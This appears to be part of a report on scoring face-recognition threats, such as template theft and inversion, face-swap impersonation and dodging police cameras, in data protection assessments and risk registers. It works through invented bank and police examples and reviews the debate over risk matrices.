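A missing row is certain evidence that the organisation did not publish a score for that threat in its DPIA. Whether it is also evidence that nobody assessed the threat depends on how often an organisation that had assessed it would leave it out. Let $p$ be the probability, before reading the DPIA, that the organisation never assessed the threat, and let $h$ be the chance that an organisation which did assess it would still leave it out of the published table. After finding no row, the probability that nobody assessed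 it is

$$P(\text{never assessed}\mid\text{no row})=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,h}.$$

Suppose that $p$ is 50%. For inversion, $h$ is probably high, because a security team could easily cover it in a separate document. If $h$ is 90%, the probability rises only to about 53%, so the missing row provides almost no information. For dodging, $h$ should be lower, because the tables already cover missed matches. If $h$ is 40%, the probability rises to about 71%. These values are guesses, but the difference between the two threats does not depend on the exact figures.

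The risk table in the British Transport Police assessment has no row for attacks on the matcher, but the force's deputy data protection officer concludes that the assessment "has set out all of the applicable risks and mitigations". That may be correct for data protection, but it would mislead a reader who took it to cover attacks on the matcher. The other forces' warning that a DPIA is not security approval is much safer.

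The published table may also differ from the register that managers use. Galasso's form includes an instruction to copy medium and high risks into the risk register. On Hertfordshire Constabulary's form, a DPIA goes on the register only if it is "high risk". The force answered that it was not, presumably because it had lowered every risk to Low. Seven risks had been High before treatment. If the treatments work less well than expected, someone who looks only at the register would not find the original ratings.

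An organisation could remove much of this uncertainty without revealing anything useful to an attacker. It could add a row for deliberate evasion and another for theft of the matcher or its templates, and state which team assessed each threat and when. Readers would then know that someone had assessed both threats, even if the results stayed secret.

These four assessments come from one country and concern one use of face recognition, so they do not show how banks, identity services or passport gates assess the same threats. Some of their omissions are reasonable for that use, but the reasons would often not apply to these other systems. In a bank's customer checks, for example, there may be no officer looking at the face, templates have to last for years, and an impersonator has money to gain.

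## Scoring inversion and evasion in a risk register: a worked example

Two invented systems show how risk scores for template theft, recovery of training faces, impersonation and dodging vary with the setting. In the first, a bank with 400,000 customers films each customer through its app and sends the video to its servers, where a purchased matcher compares the face with the customer's template in a central store. The app returns only accept or reject, and no staff member looks at the face. In the second, a police force compares passers-by with a watchlist of 2,000 people. Its matcher runs on a laptop with no network connection, an officer reviews every alert, and staff delete the watchlist within 24 hours. All probabilities, costs and scores are illustrative.

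### From assets to risks

Under ISO 31000, the international guideline on risk management, an organisation sets the scope, identifies its risks, analyses and evaluates them, treats them, and keeps reviewing the result. ISO/IEC 27005 covers the same steps for information security and ISO/IEC 23894 for AI systems. All three leave the choice of scale to the organisation.

Dorado (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Biometric Facial Identification in the Security Field*, applies ISO 31000 to a jeweller that wants a camera to recognise 15 people convicted of stealing from its shops. He recommends that an operator filter doubtful matches to limit false alerts. In case the camera misses a thief, he recommends training staff to call the police when a customer's behaviour worries them. He then advises the jeweller not to use the camera until it has consulted the data protection authority, which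 a register would record as avoiding the risk. But he treats a missed thief only as a failure of the technology and does not consider that a convicted thief might come in disguise.

An assessor can avoid that gap by listing assets before threats. The bank's assets include the templates, the decryption key, the matcher software and the customers' money. The police force's assets include the watchlist photographs, the matcher and its ability to find suspects. Both lists should also include the people whose faces were used to train the matcher, although neither organisation has dealt with them.

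The assessor next draws how face data moves through the system and marks who controls each part. On the bank's diagram, the attacker may control everything up to the server, because the attacker holds the phone. The assessor then considers each of the eight attack points, plus enrolment and training.

| Attack point | Bank | Police |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sensor | A phone, possibly the attacker's own | A public camera with officers nearby |
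| 2. Channel to the extractor | The attacker can replace the video | A cable that officers can watch |
| 3, 5 and 8. Extractor, comparison and decision | On the bank's servers | On a laptop that a thief could carry away |
| 4 and 7. Internal channels | On the bank's network | Inside the laptop |
| 6. Stored templates | 400,000, kept for years | 2,000, next to the photographs, for a day |
| Enrolment | A selfie, checked against an identity document | Photographs that staff select |
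| Training | Strangers, unless the vendor also uses customers' faces | Strangers |

Ready-made risk lists can help check this work, but they are a poor substitute for it. *Biometrics in identity management*, from the European identity research network FIDIS, has a table of 13 risks with examples, countermeasures and attack points. The table includes spoofing, injection and the spread of biometric data, but has no row for rebuilding a face, recovering training faces or deliberate dodging. One countermeasure it lists against the spread of data is to store no raw data, which offers limited protection if a thief can invert the templates.

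The assessor then writes each risk as a cause, an event and a harm. For the bank's store, the entry might read, "Because the server decrypts templates to compare them, an intruder or administrator copies them and rebuilds customers' faces, and customers cannot replace a face that others can use." The assessor scores the likelihood of the event and the impact of the harm, while treatment acts mainly on the cause. Using a rebuilt face to enter an account is a separate event with a different harm, so it needs its own likelihood.

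### Rating the attacker's effort

Laboratory success rates measure how often an attack works for a skilled team with time and equipment, but not how many people could carry it out. Evaluators of IT security products estimate this using attack potential. Common Criteria's *CEM:2022*, the manual for such evaluations, bases attack potential on the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment that an attack requires. *On security evaluation of fingerprint recognition systems*, by Henniger, Scheuermann and Kniess, assigns points to each factor.

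| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, three months 10, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Access | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

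A sum of up to 9 counts as Basic, 10 to 13 as Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 as Moderate, 20 to 24 as High, and anything above 24 as Beyond High. Henniger and colleagues made fake fingers and rated the work at 8 points, given a usable fingerprint image. They rated lifting a print from a surface at 14 and defeating a working liveness check at 22, though they wanted further study of both estimates. They rate an attack by its hardest step if it requires several, and by its easiest route if any one of several will do. A fake-finger attack is therefore High against a sensor with an effective liveness check and Moderate against one without.

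Those ratings assume that the attacker has no database linking fingerprints to names. An attacker who has stolen such a database does not need to lift a print. If rebuilding the print from a template is easy, the rating for the attack on a sensor without a liveness check drops from Moderate to Basic.

The same points can rate attacks on the bank and the police force.

| Attack | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Access | Equipment | Sum | Rating |
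|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An administrator copies the bank's templates | 0 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 11 | Enhanced-Basic |
| An outsider breaks in and copies them | 10 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 33 | Beyond High |
| A thief rebuilds faces from the copy | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 | Enhanced-Basic |
| A fraudster injects a face swap; the bank has no defence against it | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | Basic |
| The same, when the bank detects most injected video | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 20 | High |
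| A wanted person passes the police camera wearing a computed pattern | 4 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 18 | Moderate |
| A wanted person passes it looking at the ground | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Basic |

Under the easiest-route rule, the bank's rating for template theft is based on theft by an administrator, however well the bank keeps outsiders out. The police force's rating for dodging is based on people looking at the ground, so a study that made computed patterns easier to produce would not change it.

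To turn effort into likelihood, Henniger and colleagues assume that somebody carries out every possible attack, and argue that easy attacks will then be frequent because many people can carry them out. That is reasonable for face swaps, which any fraudster can try on any bank. It works badly for the administrator, because copying the templates may be easy but only a handful of people have access to them. Common Criteria evaluators also consider motivation, but according to their manual it seldom yields a probability except at the extremes.

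Motivation still helps to rank the rows. Marasco, Shehab and Rauf (2017), in *Attack Trees for System Protection against Evolving Biometric Presentation Attacks*, argue that attackers weigh their gain against the chance and consequences of being caught. They mention two cases of dodging in Japan, where one woman got past fingerprint checks after paying a surgeon to alter her fingerprints and another did so by putting special tape over hers. Two cases can't show how often dodging happens, but they support rating its likelihood higher where wanted people have no other way through.

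The points are rough. The Common Criteria manual describes its values as "not mathematically proven" and allows evaluators to adjust them. Nothing justifies counting three months of work as exactly equal to difficult access. The scale also mixes the effort of inventing an attack with the effort of repeating it. A European research project's report, *Description of metrics for the evaluation of vulnerabilities to direct attacks* (Tekampe, Merle and colleagues, 2014), recommends rating the two phases separately, because somebody may need months to find a "golden fake" that others can then copy quickly. Where several combinations of time and skill would work, the report uses the lowest rating. A CEN working draft on injection attacks also separates the phases.

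An assessor should therefore expect ratings to fall over time. Rebuilding a face from a template once took specialist research, but a proficient person can now start from published methods and a ready-made face generator. A certificate can set a minimum for some ratings. A product that passes a Common Criteria vulnerability analysis at level 3 has resisted attackers up to Enhanced-Basic, so exploiting any remaining weakness should take at least a Moderate attacker.

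### Breaking a likelihood into links

Attack potential ranks attacks but does not give a yearly chance. For that, the assessor can multiply the chances of the steps, each on the condition that the earlier ones have succeeded. Suppose that the bank's templates have a 2% chance of being stolen in a year, and that a thief who has them can rebuild matching faces in 90% of cases. Then

$$P(\text{faces exposed})=0.02\times0.90=0.018,$$

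or 1.8%. If a rebuilt face has a 5% chance of passing the live check in the app, then

$$P(\text{account entry})=0.018\times0.05=0.0009,$$

or 0.09%. The links rest on very different evidence. Laboratory results support the 90% if the thief can run the same matcher. The 2% would have to come from the bank's own incidents and those of similar organisations, and the 5% is a guess until somebody tests rebuilt faces against that particular app.

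Exposure is 20 times as likely as account entry. Both chains start with the same theft, so the ratio holds even if the 2% theft estimate is wrong, as long as the 5% is about right.

A five-point scale can hide that gap. On a scale that divides the range from 0 to 100% into equal fifths, both likelihoods score 1. The UK government's National Risk Register uses finer bands at the low end: below 0.2%, 0.2% to 1%, 1% to 5%, 5% to 25%, and above 25% (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021, *How People Understand Risk Matrices*). On these bands, exposure scores 3 and account entry scores 1, so a twentyfold difference in likelihood looks threefold.

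The 0.09% also depends on how many accounts the thief tries. If the 5% applies independently to each account, a thief who tries ten has a 40% chance of entering at least one, which raises the yearly figure to about 0.7%. With 100 accounts the figure is almost 1.8%, which nearly closes the gap. If the app's defences stop either all of the thief's faces or none, the figure stays at 0.09% however many accounts the thief tries. The register should state which case it assumes.

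#### Impersonation without a theft

Most impersonators will start with a photograph from the internet, not a stolen template. Tekampe and colleagues give a formula for a system that faces both ordinary impostors and people with fakes:

$$A=\omega S+(1-\omega)\,\mathrm{FAR},$$

where $\omega$ is the share of impostor attempts that use a fake, $S$ the share of fakes that the system accepts, and FAR its false accept rate for people who simply present their own face. If half of the attempts at the bank use fakes, the system accepts 1% of those, and the FAR is 0.01%, then $A$ is about 0.5%. A register that used only the vendor's FAR would understate the chance fiftyfold. With 200 attempts a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is

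$$1-(1-0.00505)^{200}\approx64\%.$$

The 1% for ordinary fakes is lower than the 5% for rebuilt faces because an attacker who can steal the bank's templates is probably more skilled.

The attack chain depends on the setting. *Matty McMattface* (2017), a white paper from the security consultancy NCC Group, argues that the remaining risk of face spoofing on a personal device can be low, partly because the attacker must identify a victim, obtain good pictures and then get hold of the victim's device. The consultants fooled two phone and tablet login systems with printed masks that cost $299 each, but they already had the devices. If the bank's app accepts a face from any phone, an attacker doesn't need the victim's device. Tying each account to the customer's own phone would restore that requirement.

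### The completed registers

The tables use the National Risk Register's yearly likelihood bands and a five-point impact scale from limited (1) to catastrophic (5). The score is the likelihood rating multiplied by the impact rating, as in many organisations' registers.

**Bank: remote one-to-one check with a central template store**

| Risk | Before treatment | Treatment | After treatment | Owner | Review when |
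|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft and inversion: an intruder or administrator copies readable templates and rebuilds customers' faces | 1.8%; 3 × 4 = 12 | Compare templates under encryption; give the key to a different team | 0.18%; 1 × 4 = 4 | Head of security | The bank changes matcher or key holder |
| Training faces: a thief copies the matcher and rebuilds the faces that trained it | 0.04%; 1 × 3 = 3 | Vendor removes the output layer and agrees not to train on customers | 0.004%; 1 × 3 = 3 | Head of procurement | The vendor retrains the matcher |
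| Impersonation: a fraudster injects a false face and takes a customer's money | 64%; 5 × 3 = 15 | Detect injected video; tie accounts to phones | 10%; 4 × 3 = 12 | Head of fraud | A new face-swap tool appears, or the threshold changes |
| Dodging: a customer avoids matching their own template | No gain for the customer; 1 × 1 = 1 | None | 1 × 1 = 1 | App manager | The bank starts searching for banned or duplicate customers |

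**Police: watchlist on an offline laptop with human review**

| Risk | Before treatment | Treatment | After treatment | Owner | Review when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft and inversion: a thief takes the laptop and learns who is wanted | 3%; 3 × 4 = 12 | Disk encryption; deletion within a day | 0.15%; 1 × 4 = 4 | Head of information security | The force keeps templates for longer |
| Training faces: the thief also rebuilds the faces that trained the matcher | 0.06%; 1 × 3 = 3 | Disk encryption; vendor removes the output layer | 0.0003%; 1 × 3 = 3 | Head of procurement | The vendor supplies a new version |
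| Impersonation: somebody causes an alert for a wanted person to distract officers | 0.5%; 2 × 2 = 4 | An officer compares the faces | 0.05%; 1 × 2 = 2 | Commander on site | The force wants to act on alerts without review |
| Dodging: a wanted person hides their face and later hurts somebody | 65%; 5 × 4 = 20 | Test with volunteers in caps and glasses; put officers at side exits | 46%; 5 × 4 = 20 | Senior officer for the programme | Tests or arrests reveal a new disguise |

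The figures for training faces assume a 10% chance that the file still contains the output layer and a 20% chance that the thief can link its entries to names. Each of the vendor's treatments reduces the 10% chance to 1%. With the police force's encryption, every likelihood that depends on reading the laptop falls by a factor of 20. The dodging estimate assumes that ten wanted people pass the cameras in a year, and that each has a 10% chance of hiding successfully before treatment and a 6% chance after it.

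In the police row for theft, inversion adds almost nothing because the photographs are stored with the templates. The bank's row for dodging scores 1, but it is worth keeping for its review trigger. If the bank later searches new applicants against people it has banned for fraud, those people would have a reason to dodge.

The impact ratings stay the same after treatment in every row. Encryption makes it less likely that a thief can read the templates, but it does not reduce the harm to a customer whose face is exposed. Deletion, by contrast, can reduce the number of people affected. Quick deletion protects less than the Common Criteria manual's example of a weekly key might suggest. An attack that takes two weeks is useless against a key that changes every week, but a thief who copies a template before it is deleted can spend months on it, and the victim will still have the same face.

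Several scores reflect the effects of the treatments poorly. The vendor's changes make it ten times less likely that a thief recovers training faces from the bank's copy, but the score stays at 3 because the likelihood was already in the lowest band. The police force prevents about four dodges in ten, but its score stays at 20. The bank's theft score, by contrast, is sensitive to a small change in one assumption. It drops from 12 to 4 if one thief in ten can still read the encrypted templates. If one in eight could, the likelihood would be 0.225%, which falls in the next band, and the score would be 8.

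### The dispute over risk matrices

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined the mathematics of risk matrices, which turn frequency and severity ratings into a priority. He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. It can give very different risks the same rating and rate a smaller risk above a larger one. If the more frequent risks are also the less severe ones, which the blog Eight to Late (2009) notes is common, a matrix can do worse than ranking at random.

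The bank's register has the same pattern. After treatment, impersonation scores 12 and template theft scores 4. If each successful impersonation costs £5,000, then 200 attempts a year with a 0.055% chance of success each give an expected loss of about £550 a year. A theft would expose 400,000 faces and has a 0.18% chance of happening each year, so the expected number of faces exposed is 720 a year. If the bank values the harm to each customer at £25, the expected loss is £18,000 a year, about 33 times the loss from impersonation. Template theft is the larger risk at any value above 76 pence per face, yet raising its impact to the maximum would only lift its score from 4 to 5. These figures are invented, so they do not show which risk is larger at a real bank, but they show that a correctly completed matrix can rank the two in the wrong order.

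Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, discusses 24 problems with risk matrices and concludes that organisations should replace them with fully quantitative methods. However, a figure such as 0.09% looks more certain than it is. If the chance of theft is between 0.5% and 5%, of reconstruction between 70% and 100%, and of passing the live check between 0.5% and 30%, the chance of account entry is between about 0.002% and 1.5%. That range is far wider than the twentyfold gap. But choosing band 1 for account entry involves the same guesses without showing them, whereas a register that uses figures can print the range. Most of the range comes from uncertainty about the live check, so the bank would narrow it more by spending money on testing rebuilt faces against the app than on another review of the network.

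Defenders reply that Cox called for caution, not abolition. Julian Talbot, who writes as a practitioner, agrees with the caution but objects that the only table defining consequences in Cox's paper is a poor one. Better definitions would help two assessors reach the same rating, but they cannot prevent the compression that comes from putting a wide range of probabilities into five bands. JPT, a petroleum engineering journal, describes a review of 30 papers that recommend matrices as best practice. Its list of known flaws includes inconsistent decisions about which risks to accept and centring bias, a tendency to avoid the ends of the scale.

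Risk matrices are also useful for reasons unrelated to arithmetic. Sutherland and colleagues note that risk managers often use them as a prompt to think through what could happen and what to do about it. The police assessments suggest why this matters. Their table had no row for a wanted person avoiding the cameras, so nobody had to explain how that might happen. An owner and a review date also give somebody a reason to return to the risk. An organisation can get these benefits from a row without multiplying two ratings. Pickering's *Risk matrices* lists other uses, including ranking risks, justifying an action and showing that a control has worked. The arithmetic does matter for those uses, and the unchanged scores for dodging and training faces show how it can fail.

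Relabelling the matrix's likelihood bands can preserve much of the difference between risks that the usual labels lose. In two online experiments with 2,699 people, Sutherland and colleagues found that a matrix was not always better than a short text at conveying risks, but that it was easier to understand when its labels grew in proportion to the bands. They labelled the five likelihood bands 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5. The participants judged hypothetical flood risks, so the result may not hold for security staff who use matrices every week. On the bank's figures, exposure of faces would score 25 for likelihood and account entry would score 1, which is close to the true ratio of 20 between their likelihoods. One more column could show the likelihoods themselves, 1.8% and 0.09%, each with its range.
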